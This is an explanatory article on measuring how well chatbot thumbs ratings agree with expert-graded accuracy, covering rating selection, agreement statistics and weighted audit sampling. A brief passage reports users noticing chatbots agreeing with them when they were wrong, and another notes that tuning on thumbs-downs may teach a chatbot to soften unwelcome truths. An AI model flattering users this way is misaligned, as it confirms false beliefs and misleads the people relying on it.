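# Measuring how well thumbs ratings correlate with expert-graded chatbot accuracy

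## What thumbs ratings and expert grades record

Thumbs ratings are the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that users can voluntarily give to a chatbot's answers or to whole conversations. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all collect them. Developers use them to track how a product is doing, and sometimes to train later models. They cost almost nothing to gather and come from the product's intended users, but a rise in thumbs-up may not mean a rise in correct answers.

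The usual measure of correctness is an expert grade, a qualified person's judgement of an answer against a written rubric. Accuracy here means the share of answers that experts grade as correct. Expert grades are slow and expensive to collect, so they are usually few. Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, had two rheumatologists grade 100 of the 6,291 answers that their chatbots gave to German patients. For the full set they used an LLM grader, a language model that grades answers in place of an expert or alongside one. The patients rated 2,671 answers without pay.

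Two ratios describe any collection of thumbs ratings. The rating rate is the share of all answers that receive a thumbs rating. The positivity rate is the share of thumbs ratings that are thumbs-up. Neither ratio is defined in terms of accuracy, and whether they reflect it depends on what happens between a user seeing an answer and the system logging a rating.

### From the screen to the log

Suppose an employee asks her company's chatbot how many days of unused leave she can carry into next year. The chatbot answers "ten" in a clear, friendly paragraph, but the company's policy allows five. Someone from the personnel department who checked the answer against the policy would mark it wrong. The employee's rating will match that grade only if she notices the error, bothers to rate the answer, and presses thumbs-down.

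A user who asks about a policy because she doesn't know a figure may not notice that the answer is wrong, since the wording doesn't reveal the mistake. She could look up the policy, but she was hoping to avoid that work. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 users of conversational agents for *Feedback by Design* and heard several times about people skipping this check. One participant looked only at an answer's overall structure and called it "more of a gut check". Another simply copied and pasted when short of time. Some did check facts and citations in research work, but complained of the effort. Sixteen interviews can't establish how often users miss errors, but they do show that some users accept answers without verifying them. In *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps*, Google asks anyone who sees a hallucination (an invented statement presented as fact) to click thumbs-down,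 which can only capture the errors that users notice.

Even if a colleague later mentions the five-day limit and the employee realises that the chatbot was wrong, she may not leave a rating. The people Sharma and colleagues interviewed mostly reworded the request, started a new conversation, tried a different chatbot or finished the job themselves. Of the five inexperienced users, some had not known they could give feedback, and others remarked that ChatGPT had never asked them for it. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) found something similar in *Constraining Participation*, which surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Among the 78 respondents in the group that had sent no feedback through the interface, the most common reason was not knowing about the option (34.6%). Daily users were somewhat more likely than others to have given thumbs ratings. The association was weak and the sample was not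 representative, but if the pattern holds more widely, ratings over-represent the questions that habitual users ask.

If the employee does rate, her single click reflects everything she thinks about the exchange. Had the chatbot correctly told her "five", she might have pressed thumbs-down because the policy annoyed her. Length and tone also affect the rating. In the German rheumatology study, users who disliked an answer had to choose a main reason, and they chose "insufficient" for 65.8% of the 190 dislikes. That is mostly a complaint about missing detail, which the researchers graded separately from correctness. One patient began a comment with "Professionally accurate answer" and then asked for a paragraph comparing two kinds of scan. Users may also like a wrong answer. Several of Sharma and colleagues' interviewees had noticed chatbots agreeing with them even when the interviewees were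 wrong. A user who doesn't notice this gets a satisfying confirmation of a false belief.

The employee may press thumbs-up in October and discover the real limit only in January. In the ChatGPT interface that Cooper and Zafiroglu examined, users could not change a rating after submitting it, so the thumbs-up would stay in the log.

The log also holds traces that nobody asked her for. A behavioural signal is something a user does that the system logs without requesting a rating. Three of them matter for accuracy:

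- a regeneration, which is a user's request for a new answer to the same prompt;
- a copy event, a logged action in which the user copies all or part of an answer;
- a follow-up correction, a later message saying that the previous answer was wrong, with or without the right answer.

These signals are appealing partly because they don't interrupt users. Because asking for ratings can be disruptive, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied feedback that users leave in the conversation itself in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. These signals can also miss errors. If the employee pastes "ten days" into an email to her manager, the log records a copy event even though the answer is wrong.

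### What the buttons ask

What a rating can mean depends partly on the wording of the feedback form. Cloudscape's *Generative AI feedback*, guidance from Amazon Web Services' design system, describes the thumbs as a way to tell the product team whether a response was helpful. ServiceNow's *Provide feedback on Now Assist Multi-Content Response Genius Result answers*, the manual for a workplace search assistant, tells users to choose thumbs-up if the answer "provided the information you wanted". The employee with her ten days of leave could give a thumbs-up by either standard. Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* gives Gemini's labels as "Good response" and "Bad response", which leave users to decide what good means. If the button were marked "Correct", users would be judging accuracy, as experts do, but they often can't tell whether an answer is accurate.

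Many forms, including those of ServiceNow and the rheumatology chatbots, ask for a reason only after a thumbs-down. Cloudscape recommends this, and advises designers to ask few follow-up questions so that users do not abandon the form. The developer therefore learns very little about why people liked an answer. A thumbs-up from a user who checked the facts looks the same in the data as one from a user who enjoyed the tone. Google's form is a little better because users can attach an optional reason to either rating.

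A chatbot's interface limits who can rate its answers and when. Gemini's rating buttons appear below each response, so users see them before they have had a chance to act on the advice, and only signed-in users can use them. In 2023, ChatGPT showed a separate prompt after users regenerated a response, letting them mark the new answer as better, worse or the same. This comparison gives different information from a thumbs-up, because the better of two answers can still be wrong.

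Rating systems also differ in whether they store the conversation along with the rating. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a prompt asks how Claude is doing "this session". Anthropic's *Data usage* describes the result as "a simple product satisfaction metric" and distinguishes it from thumbs feedback. The prompt records only the rating, so an expert has nothing to grade unless the user agrees to a second request to share the transcript. When a user clicks a thumb in the Claude chatbot, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* A grader can then see what the user asked earlier, which often matters for judging the answer. Anthropic also removes the link to the user's identity before using the feedback, and does not combine it with that user's other conversations. This protects privacy but prevents an analyst from comparing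 the conversations a person rated with the ones the same person left unrated.

Researchers sometimes count thumbs ratings by conversation instead of by answer. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) did this for about 100,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot in which the user had given at least one thumbs reaction. A long conversation with a single thumbs-down can then count as one negative case even if most of its answers were fine. To compare ratings with expert grades, researchers need to have the experts grade the same unit that the users rated.

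### The four-cell table

Once an answer has both a thumbs rating and an expert grade, it belongs in one of four cells.

| | Expert grade: correct | Expert grade: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Thumbs-up** | A cook asks for 350°F in Celsius, reads 177, and the cake comes out well. | An employee reads that she can carry over ten days of leave and never learns that the limit is five. |
| **Thumbs-down** | A traveller with a non-refundable ticket asks for a way to get the money back, and the chatbot correctly answers that there is none. | A bookkeeper pastes a suggested formula into a spreadsheet and gets an error message. |

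Liked, correct answers include some that users tested and some that users would have liked just as much if they were wrong. Liked, wrong answers are errors that users missed, and a developer who relies on ratings will count them as successes. Users dislike correct answers when the facts are unwelcome, when they object to the length or tone, or when they are mistaken themselves. Disliked, wrong answers are errors that users caught, and these are likely to be errors that become obvious in use, such as a broken formula. A wrong date in a history essay doesn't produce an error message, so the same chatbot's ratings may follow accuracy quite well on spreadsheet questions and badly on history.

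Most answers get no thumbs rating, so they can't be used to compare ratings with expert grades. In *From Metrics to Meaning*, Zhao, Patterson and colleagues report on a chatbot inside Amazon that received 8,029 questions over two months. Users rated 270 of the answers, about 3%. The thumbs data don't show whether the other 7,759 were correct.

### Why the positivity rate is not an accuracy figure

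Of the 270 ratings at Amazon, 41 were thumbs-up, a positivity rate of about 15%. The rheumatology chatbots had a rating rate of 42.5% and a positivity rate of 92.9%. These positivity rates don't establish how accurate the chatbots were. The LLM grader in the rheumatology study graded 79.1% of all answers as fully correct, well below the positivity rate, and Zhao and colleagues give no accuracy figure to compare with their 15%.

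Some algebra shows how far the two quantities can separate. Let *a* be accuracy. Let *r₁* be the chance that a user rates a correct answer and *r₀* the chance that a user rates a wrong one. Let *u₁* and *u₀* be the chances that those ratings are thumbs-up. Then

positivity rate = [*a r₁u₁* + (1 − *a*) *r₀u₀*] / [*a r₁* + (1 − *a*) *r₀*]

Accuracy is one of five unknowns on the right-hand side. Even if users never misjudge an answer, so that *u₁* is 1 and *u₀* is 0, the positivity rate can take almost any value, depending on the two rating chances. For example, suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are correct. If users rate 1% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones, the log contains 8 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, a positivity rate of 29%. If they instead rate 10% of the correct answers and 1% of the wrong ones, it contains 80 thumbs-up and 2 thumbs-down, a positivity rate of 98% at the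 same 80% accuracy.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, call such data "missing not at random" because the chance of seeing a rating depends on the quality the analyst wants to estimate. They assume that dissatisfied users are more likely to rate, and cite a deployed system whose ratings suggested 34% quality where a corrected estimate gave 83%. The 83% is a model's estimate from their earlier publication of the correction method, not a count of graded answers. Their "true quality" is the share of answers a person would find satisfactory, so a perfect correction would recover the satisfaction of all users, including those who believed something false.

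The distortion may not always run in that direction. The rheumatology patients learned of the chatbots through their doctors and patient organisations and chose to use them, so they may have been more willing to praise than to complain, although the study has no data on why people rated.

### Two questions for an audit

The level of the positivity rate is thus a poor guide to accuracy, but ratings might still be useful in two other ways, and an audit that compares them with expert grades can test both. First, answers with a thumbs-up might be correct more often than answers with a thumbs-down. Second, when a developer replaces one version of a model with another, the positivity rate might move in the same direction as accuracy. Developers also score new versions on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers or grading rules. But hand-made test questions may differ from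 what people ask, as Tomlinson and colleagues point out, so developers cannot assume that a benchmark score reflects accuracy in real use.

A signal can pass one of these tests and fail the other. For example, users might always press thumbs-up for correct answers and thumbs-down for wrong ones. If the old version is 80% accurate and users rate 2% of its answers regardless of quality, the positivity rate is also 80%. The new version is 85% accurate, but it is released with a more prominent thumbs-down button, and users now rate 6% of wrong answers while still rating 2% of correct ones. The positivity rate falls to about 65%, even though accuracy rose and every rating was correct.

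Thumbs ratings can also be nearly useless for judging a single answer but still detect a change in average accuracy. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 72% of the correct answers they rate and 68% of the wrong ones, and are equally likely to rate either kind. If accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, the positivity rate rises only from 71.2% to 71.6%. With a million ratings for each version, that difference would be much larger than chance would be likely to produce, but it would be meaningful only if users' rating habits had stayed the same between versions.

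Real data hint that grouped ratings can carry a signal. Tomlinson and colleagues sorted the Copilot conversations by work activity, such as writing or data analysis. Activities with a larger share of thumbs-up also tended to have a larger share of tasks that an LLM classifier judged complete, with a correlation above 0.75. They used this correlation to support the classifier, so using the classifier to validate the thumbs ratings would be circular. A completed task can also contain errors. On another set of conversations, people agreed with the classifier only weakly, about as much as they agreed with one another.

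## Choosing the measure of agreement

Analysts often reduce the four counts in the table of rated answers to a single figure, and their choice of figure can make the same ratings look like a strong or weak indicator of accuracy. In the example below, the odds ratio is large by one published convention, but the correlation is modest and most thumbs-downs are on correct answers.

The measures are easier to follow if we think of a thumbs rating as a medical test. Researchers evaluate a medical test by comparing its results with a reference standard, the best available way of establishing who is ill. Here a thumbs-down marks an answer as wrong, a thumbs-up marks it as correct, and the expert grade is the reference standard. The arithmetic is the same, and medical statisticians have already found many of the ways it can mislead.

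### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers, and experts grade 90,000 as correct and 10,000 as wrong, so accuracy is 90%. Users give a thumbs-up to 2.0% of the correct answers and a thumbs-down to 0.4%. For the wrong answers, both rates are 1.5%.

| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thumbs-down** | 150 (*A*) | 360 (*B*) | 510 |
| **Thumbs-up** | 150 (*C*) | 1,800 (*D*) | 1,950 |
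| **No rating** | 9,700 | 87,840 | 97,540 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |

The positivity rate is 1,950 out of 2,460, or 79.3%, almost 11 points below accuracy. Four other shares come straight from the lettered cells.

| Measure | Formula | Value here | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | *A* / (*A* + *C*) | 150 / 300 = 50% | When users rate a wrong answer, how often do they dislike it? |
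| Specificity | *D* / (*B* + *D*) | 1,800 / 2,160 = 83% | When users rate a correct answer, how often do they like it? |
| Share of thumbs-downs that are real errors | *A* / (*A* + *B*) | 150 / 510 = 29% | How likely is a disliked answer to be wrong? |
| Share of thumbs-ups that are wrong | *C* / (*C* + *D*) | 150 / 1,950 = 7.7% | How likely is a liked answer to be wrong? |

Only 29% of thumbs-downs are real errors because, although a wrong answer is almost four times as likely as a correct one to get a thumbs-down, there are nine times as many correct answers. If users behaved the same way but the chatbot were only 50% accurate, 79% of thumbs-downs would be real errors. At 99% accuracy, less than 4% would be. A thumbs-down therefore becomes a worse guide to errors as the chatbot improves, even if users judge answers as well as before.

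Sensitivity can mislead because it covers only rated answers. Users gave a thumbs-down to 50% of the errors they rated, but they left 9,700 errors unrated, so they flagged only 1.5% of all errors. A developer could truthfully report either figure as "the share of errors that users flag".

Neither sensitivity nor specificity has accuracy in its formula, but both still vary with the setting and with the definition of the reference standard, as Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015) warn in *STARD 2015*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical tests. A sensitivity measured on coding questions may not hold for legal ones. The example also leaves out two practical problems: experts usually grade only some of the answers, which can distort several of these figures, and experts make mistakes.

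### The odds ratio

The odds ratio divides the odds that a disliked answer is wrong by the odds that a liked answer is wrong:

odds ratio = (*A*/*B*) / (*C*/*D*) = *AD* / *BC* = (150 × 1,800) / (360 × 150) = 5

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that ratings and grades were unrelated. The measure's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on how common errors are. *Conditional Relative Odds Ratio and Comparison of Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* (Suzuki, 2006) gives the example of a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, which has an odds ratio of 36 whether 1% or 50% of patients are ill. This makes the odds ratio useful for comparing topics or chatbots that differ in accuracy.

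A confidence interval for the odds ratio is also easy to calculate. The variance of the natural logarithm of the odds ratio is 1/*A* + 1/*B* + 1/*C* + 1/*D*, which is 0.0167 here, so the standard error is 0.129. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of ln 5 and exponentiating gives a 95% interval of 3.9 to 6.4.

The odds ratio doesn't show which mistakes users make. Suzuki points out that a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has the same odds ratio, 81, as one with 99% sensitivity and 45% specificity. The second test would wrongly flag more than half of healthy patients.

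A poor detector can also have a high odds ratio. *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies* gives the example of a genetic marker with an odds ratio of 10. If the marker catches 80% of people with a disease, it also wrongly flags about 29% of people without the disease. By the same arithmetic, if thumbs ratings had an odds ratio of 5 and caught 80% of the errors among rated answers, they would also flag 44% of the correct answers in that group.

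### The phi coefficient and its ceiling

Anyone who codes thumbs and grades as zeros and ones and asks a spreadsheet for the correlation will get the phi coefficient:

phi = (*AD* − *BC*) / √[(*A* + *B*)(*C* + *D*)(*A* + *C*)(*B* + *D*)]

In the example, phi is 216,000 / 802,768, or about 0.27. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a comparison of agreement coefficients, notes that phi is identical to Pearson's *r* for a two-by-two table. Phi is also the Matthews correlation coefficient used in machine learning.

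Most people read a correlation against a maximum of 1, but phi can reach 1 only if the number of thumbs-downs equals the number of rated errors. Here there are 510 thumbs-downs and 300 rated errors. Even if users disliked every one of those errors, the other 210 thumbs-downs would have to fall on correct answers. Let *p* be the share of rated answers that are wrong (12.2%) and *q* the share that get a thumbs-down (20.7%). When *p* is smaller than *q*, the ceiling is

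maximum phi = √[*p*(1 − *q*) / (*q*(1 − *p*))]

which is about 0.73 here. The observed phi is thus 37% of the highest value possible with these totals. Olivier and Bell (2013), in *Effect Sizes for 2×2 Contingency Tables*, describe this ratio of phi to its maximum, but pass on a warning about using it when the two base rates are far apart. The ceiling doesn't excuse a low phi, either. If users press thumbs-down more often than the chatbot makes mistakes, some of those presses really are false alarms.

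The verbal label for the strength of the relationship depends on the measure. By the psychologist Jacob Cohen's convention, a phi of 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large, so 0.27 falls just short of medium. Olivier and Bell propose thresholds of 1.22, 1.86 and 3.00 for odds ratios, which makes an odds ratio of 5 large. They intended these thresholds mainly for planning studies with two groups of equal size, and advise researchers who know what difference would be practically meaningful to use that instead.

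### Why kappa can be low when agreement is high

Raw agreement is the share of rated answers on which thumb and grade match, (*A* + *D*) / *n*, where *n* is the number of rated answers. Here it is 1,950 out of 2,460, or 79.3%. (It equals the positivity rate only because *A* and *C* happen to be the same.) This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because users who pressed thumbs-up on every answer would agree with the experts 87.8% of the time and never catch an error.

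Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the raw agreement. *P*ₑ is the agreement expected if ratings and grades had the same totals but were unrelated, which is (510 × 300 + 1,950 × 2,160) / 2,460², or 72.1%. Kappa is therefore about 0.26. It is zero for users who always press thumbs-up.

When one category dominates, chance agreement is high, so kappa can be low even if two raters nearly always agree. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) illustrates it with two sets of 100 cases, each with 85% raw agreement. In the first set, both raters put about half the cases in each category, and kappa is 0.70. In the second, one rater put 85 cases in one category and the other rater put 90 in the same category, and kappa is 0.32.

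Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) report a more extreme case in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether the researchers had randomised individuals or communities. They agreed 84% of the time, but kappa was only 0.04 because nearly all the trials had randomised individuals. Zec and colleagues calculate that this gap between agreement and kappa becomes noticeable once one category holds more than about 60% of cases. In any audit of a reasonably accurate chatbot, correct answers will exceed that share.

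They recommend Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two categories, it replaces kappa's *P*ₑ with 2*m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the average share of items that the two raters put in one of the categories. Wilhelmi and colleagues used AC1, and a related coefficient for ordered scales, to compare their LLM's judgements with those of physicians. These measures suit that comparison because the LLM and the physicians were meant to apply the same definitions to the same material.

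AC1 is a poor choice for thumbs ratings. In the worked example it is 0.71, compared with a kappa of 0.26, but it would be 0.86 if users always pressed thumbs-up. The B-statistic, which Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer, has the same problem, with a value of 0.75 for the real ratings and 0.88 if users always pressed thumbs-up. Agreement on the many correct answers raises both coefficients, but the purpose of treating a thumbs-down as a test is to find the few wrong ones. The low kappa is a better indication of how well the ratings do this.

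### The area under the ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a test's sensitivity against its false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) as the threshold for a positive result changes. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises the graph in one number, the chance that the test ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

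This works well for a signal with many levels, such as a score from 0 to 100. A thumb has only two, so the pair of answers will often have the same rating, and the result depends on how the analyst treats ties. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, proves that there are two simple cases:

- if ties count as half a success, AUC = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2, which is 0.67 in the example;
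- if ties count as failures, AUC = sensitivity × specificity, which is 0.42.

The lower figure looks worse than chance, although these ratings clearly carry some information. Most software uses the half-success rule, but Muschelli found two commands in the statistics package Stata that gave 0.604 and 0.364 for the same data. An analyst who reports an AUC for thumbs should therefore say how it handles ties. Under the half-success rule, the AUC for thumbs is the average of sensitivity and specificity, also known as balanced accuracy. *Limitations of Only Reporting the Odds Ratio* recommends reporting both AUC and balanced accuracy alongside an odds ratio, but for thumbs the two would be the same number.

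Which answers the analyst includes matters even more. If the analyst includes all 100,000 answers, places "no rating" between thumbs-down and thumbs-up, and counts ties as half, the AUC falls from 0.67 to 0.51. It falls because very few answers are rated, although the ratings separate wrong answers from correct ones moderately well among those that are.

### Why a correlation needs its table

If *B* and *C* were swapped for a second chatbot, its users would dislike 150 wrong answers and 150 correct ones, and like 360 wrong answers and 1,800 correct ones. Phi would still be 0.27, and kappa and the odds ratio would also stay the same, so none of these measures would distinguish the two chatbots. But half of the thumbs-downs would now be for real errors instead of 29%, and 16.7% of the thumbs-ups would be for wrong answers instead of 7.7%. A team looking for bugs would prefer the second chatbot's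 ratings, while a team that wanted to rely on liked answers would prefer the first's.

Any report of a correlation between ratings and accuracy should also give the four counts behind it, which are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers that got a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Medical research already has a similar rule. The checklist by Bossuyt and colleagues includes the full cross-tabulation, as well as estimates with a measure of their precision. A later guideline for dentistry, *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics*, explains that the table lets readers check the reported figures and work out others. For thumbs ratings, the table should also have a row for unrated answers, with a note if its counts are estimates.

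A significance test can't replace a measure of agreement, because its result also depends on the number of cases. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) compared thumbs ratings with the sentiment of developers' messages to an AI assistant, not with accuracy. On the 32 turns that had both, the chi-square statistic was 7.98, with a p-value below 0.01. Chi-square equals the number of cases times phi squared, so phi was about 0.50. In the invented example, phi is only about half as strong, but chi-square is about 178, over twenty times as large, because there are 2,460 ratings. Neither chi-square nor phi shows how many thumbs-downs were false alarms.

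"Correlation" can also mean correlation across groups of answers, as in Tomlinson and colleagues' comparison of work activities. Averaging over many conversations removes much of the noise in individual ratings, so this correlation can be high even when phi is low.

### Matching the measure to the purpose

A team that wants to **find errors to fix** needs to know what share of thumbs-downs are real errors. At 29%, a reviewer reads about 3.4 disliked answers for each error found, compared with 10 answers chosen at random. The thumbs-down roughly triples the yield. The 95% confidence interval for a share *s* based on *k* answers is approximately

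*s* ± 1.96 × √[*s*(1 − *s*) / *k*]

With 510 graded thumbs-downs, the interval is 25.5% to 33.4%. With only 51, it would be about 17% to 42%, and the reviewer might need to read from two to six answers per error. Both intervals are calculated as if the ratings were independent, so they are too narrow if a few users supplied many of the ratings.

The team should report this share next to the 1.5% of all errors that thumbs-downs catch, because reviewing disliked answers can be efficient and still miss nearly all errors. It also shouldn't count the 360 disliked but correct answers as accuracy failures. tianpan.co's *The Thumbs-Down on the Right Answer*, a practitioner's blog post, suggests counting them separately, since a developer who adjusts a chatbot to avoid such answers may teach it to soften unwelcome truths.

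Agreement measures are the wrong tool for **estimating accuracy**, which requires only expert grades, not thumbs ratings. If experts grade 500 answers drawn at random from the whole log and find 450 correct, the estimate is 90%, with an interval of about 87% to 93%. Grading all 2,460 rated answers would take nearly five times as much work and give a lower figure, 87.8%, because users rate wrong answers slightly more often than correct ones.

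A team could try to save on later grading by reusing the sensitivity and specificity from an earlier audit. If *t* is the new share of ratings that are thumbs-down, then

error rate = [*t* − (1 − specificity)] / [sensitivity − (1 − specificity)]

In the example, this gives (20.7% − 16.7%) / (50% − 16.7%), or about 12.2%. That is the correct error rate for rated answers, but the rate for all answers is 10%. Dividing by a third also triples any random error in *t*. The method works only if sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same since the audit, which the team can't check without more grades.

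Someone deciding whether to trust a dashboard of thumbs ratings should compare the error rate of liked answers with that of unrated ones. In the example, 7.7% of liked answers and 9.9% of unrated answers are wrong, so a thumbs-up is only weak evidence that an answer is correct. If the chatbot's error rate fell from 10% to 5% and users kept the same rating habits, positivity would rise only from 79.3% to 81.3%. A single audit can't show whether those habits will last, so the developer has to repeat it.

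## Drawing the sample of answers to grade

A team that has its experts grade only disliked answers, perhaps because it already reviews those to find bugs, can't learn how often users like a wrong answer. In the 100,000-answer example, the team would learn that 29% of disliked answers are wrong. But every wrong answer in the sample would have a thumbs-down, so users would appear to dislike 100% of wrong answers.

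Grading all 2,460 rated answers would reveal the errors in answers that users liked, but it would miss the 9,700 of 10,000 errors that are in unrated answers. The team needs to grade liked, disliked and unrated answers. The sample doesn't have to contain them in their natural proportions, as long as the analysis accounts for how the team chose the answers.

### Verification bias

Verification bias arises in a chatbot audit when an answer's rating affects the chance that experts grade it and the analysis ignores this. Begg and Greenes analysed this bias in 1983 for medical tests, where it can arise because the reference standard is expensive or unpleasant. For example, doctors often order a biopsy after a worrying scan but seldom after a normal one, so a study of biopsied patients contains few of the cancers that the scan missed.

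Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 have cancer confirmed. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among biopsied patients, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans have a biopsy, so that whole group probably contains about 50 cancers. Three-quarters of those with abnormal scans have one, which suggests about 67 cancers in that group. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

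### Weighting the grades

The chatbot team can make the same correction if it draws answers at random within each rating group and weights each graded answer by one divided by its chance of selection. *Evaluating Binary Outcome Classifiers Estimated from Survey Data* describes such a weight as the number of individuals in the population that one sampled individual represents.

| Rating | In the log | Graded | Found wrong | Weight | Estimated wrong in the log |
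|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Thumbs-down** | 510 | 200 | 59 | 2.55 | 150 |
| **Thumbs-up** | 1,950 | 200 | 15 | 9.75 | 146 |
| **None** | 97,540 | 400 | 40 | 243.85 | 9,754 |
| **Total** | 100,000 | 800 | 114 | | 10,050 |

The weights change some results a great deal and others not at all.

| Measure | Unweighted | Weighted | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity among rated answers | 80% | 51% | 50% |
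| Specificity among rated answers | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| Share of all errors that got a thumbs-down | 52% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Error rate of all answers | 14% | 10% | 10% |
| Share of thumbs-downs that are real errors | 29.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% |
| Odds ratio | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.0 |

Without weights, the team would conclude that users flag half of the chatbot's errors, when they flag about one in 67. The share of thumbs-downs that are real errors needs no correction, because every answer with a thumbs-down has the same weight. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* makes the same point about medical tests, on the condition that only the test result influenced who got the reference standard. The odds ratio also needs no correction, because the weights cancel out in its formula.

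### Answers or conversations

Experts should grade the same unit that users rated, so if a rating covers a whole conversation, the study needs a rule for combining the grades of the individual answers into one.

The rule for grading a whole conversation can greatly change the measured accuracy. If a chatbot gets 90% of its answers right and its errors are independent, about 65% of ten-answer conversations contain at least one wrong answer. Its accuracy would be about 35% under a rule that fails any conversation with an error, but much higher under a rule that counts only errors in the answer to the user's main question. The team should choose the rule before it sees the ratings.

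Drawing conversations at random and then grading one answer from each also gives answers unequal chances of selection. An answer in a ten-answer conversation is one-tenth as likely to enter the sample as an answer that is the only one in its conversation, so it needs ten times the weight.

### Choosing the groups

Strata are groups that statisticians sample separately. Rating is the obvious basis for strata in this audit, because a simple random sample of 800 answers would contain only about 4 thumbs-downs and 16 thumbs-ups. The audit can also stratify by topic, which guarantees enough grades to show whether ratings follow accuracy better on, say, spreadsheet formulas than on history. Zhao and colleagues took a random sample stratified by question theme when they had too many questions to analyse in full.

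The team may also want a stratum for answers where a mistake could do serious harm. If 1,000 of the unrated answers concern medication doses, a random draw of 400 unrated answers would include about four of them. The team could instead grade 100 dose answers and give each a weight of 10. This would give it a usable error rate for dose answers without exaggerating their effect on overall accuracy.

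Each extra division of the sample leaves fewer grades in each stratum. Three rating groups, ten topics and two levels of risk make 60 strata, so 800 grades would allow only about 13 per stratum. It is usually better to divide only the large unrated group by topic, or to combine topics that share the same experts.

### How many to grade in each group

The best division of grades depends on what the team wants to estimate. The 400 grades on rated answers contribute almost nothing to the estimate of overall accuracy, because rated answers make up only 2.5% of the log. The design above estimates an error rate of 10% with a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 2.9 percentage points, compared with plus or minus 2.1 points for a simple random sample of 800. The team accepts the wider interval to get enough rated answers to test the ratings.

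The sensitivity estimate of 51% has an interval of roughly 38% to 64%, which is wide mostly because graders found only 15 wrong answers among the thumbs-ups. If the team had graded just 20 thumbs-ups, the estimate would have been 100% if none were wrong, 61% if one was, and 44% if two were.

Cronin and Vickers found this instability in published medical research. One study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because no patient with a negative test was found to have the disease. One such patient would have lowered the figure to 70%. Weighting removes the bias on average but greatly magnifies the effect of chance differences in small counts.

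If a team can grade 400 rated answers, grading about 120 thumbs-downs and 280 thumbs-ups gives the narrowest interval for sensitivity. The team can find a suitable split by first grading 50 answers from each group, then grading more from the group where errors are rarer.

### Several answers from one user

The intervals above assume independent answers, but one user may ask about the same difficult subject all week, or press thumbs-down whenever an answer is long. Survey statisticians measure the effect with the formula

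design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of graded answers per user and *ρ* is the correlation between grades for the same user. If the 400 unrated answers came from 80 users with five answers each, and *ρ* were 0.2, the design effect would be 1.8. Those 400 grades would be worth about 222 independent ones, and the interval of plus or minus 2.9 points would grow to 3.9.

The simplest precaution is to grade at most one answer per user in each stratum and weight it by the number of answers that user had there. The team can also keep all the answers and use a bootstrap, which recalculates the estimate many times on samples redrawn from the data. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends resampling "at the unit that matches the evaluation design". Here the unit is the user, so each redraw should keep all of a user's answers together. Neither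 method works if the log doesn't show which answers belong to the same person.

### Which conversations the team may read

Privacy rules may exclude part of the log. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, wanted to track how people's use of Claude changed over a year, but Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. It keeps conversations with thumbs ratings longer, so they sampled over 500,000 of those, stratified by month. They warn that these conversations differ from general traffic and may over-represent problematic ones.

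The team must draw its unrated answers before the company deletes them. A deleted answer has no chance of selection, and no weighting can make up for its absence. Similarly, if experts may read only the conversations of users who have given permission, the results describe just those users. The team should then report what share of the log those users produced.

Language models can process conversations that no employee reads. Sharma and colleagues used them to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations and write summaries that left out private details. Experts are still needed, because someone has to check the models' judgements against human ones on conversations people are allowed to see.

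### What weighting cannot repair

Weighting works because the team knows every answer's chance of selection. If something else influenced the choice, the weights are wrong. Suppose users left comments on 200 of the 510 thumbs-downs, and 90 of those commented answers were wrong. If a reviewer graded only these 200 because they were easier to understand, the team would estimate that the log contains 230 wrong answers with a thumbs-down instead of 150, and that sensitivity is 61% instead of 51%. The team can avoid this by drawing at random or by making commented answers a separate stratum. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* describes a version of Begg and Greenes's method that similarly allows for other recorded information that affected which patients were checked. It still assumes that nothing missing from the records influenced doctors' decisions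 about whom to check.

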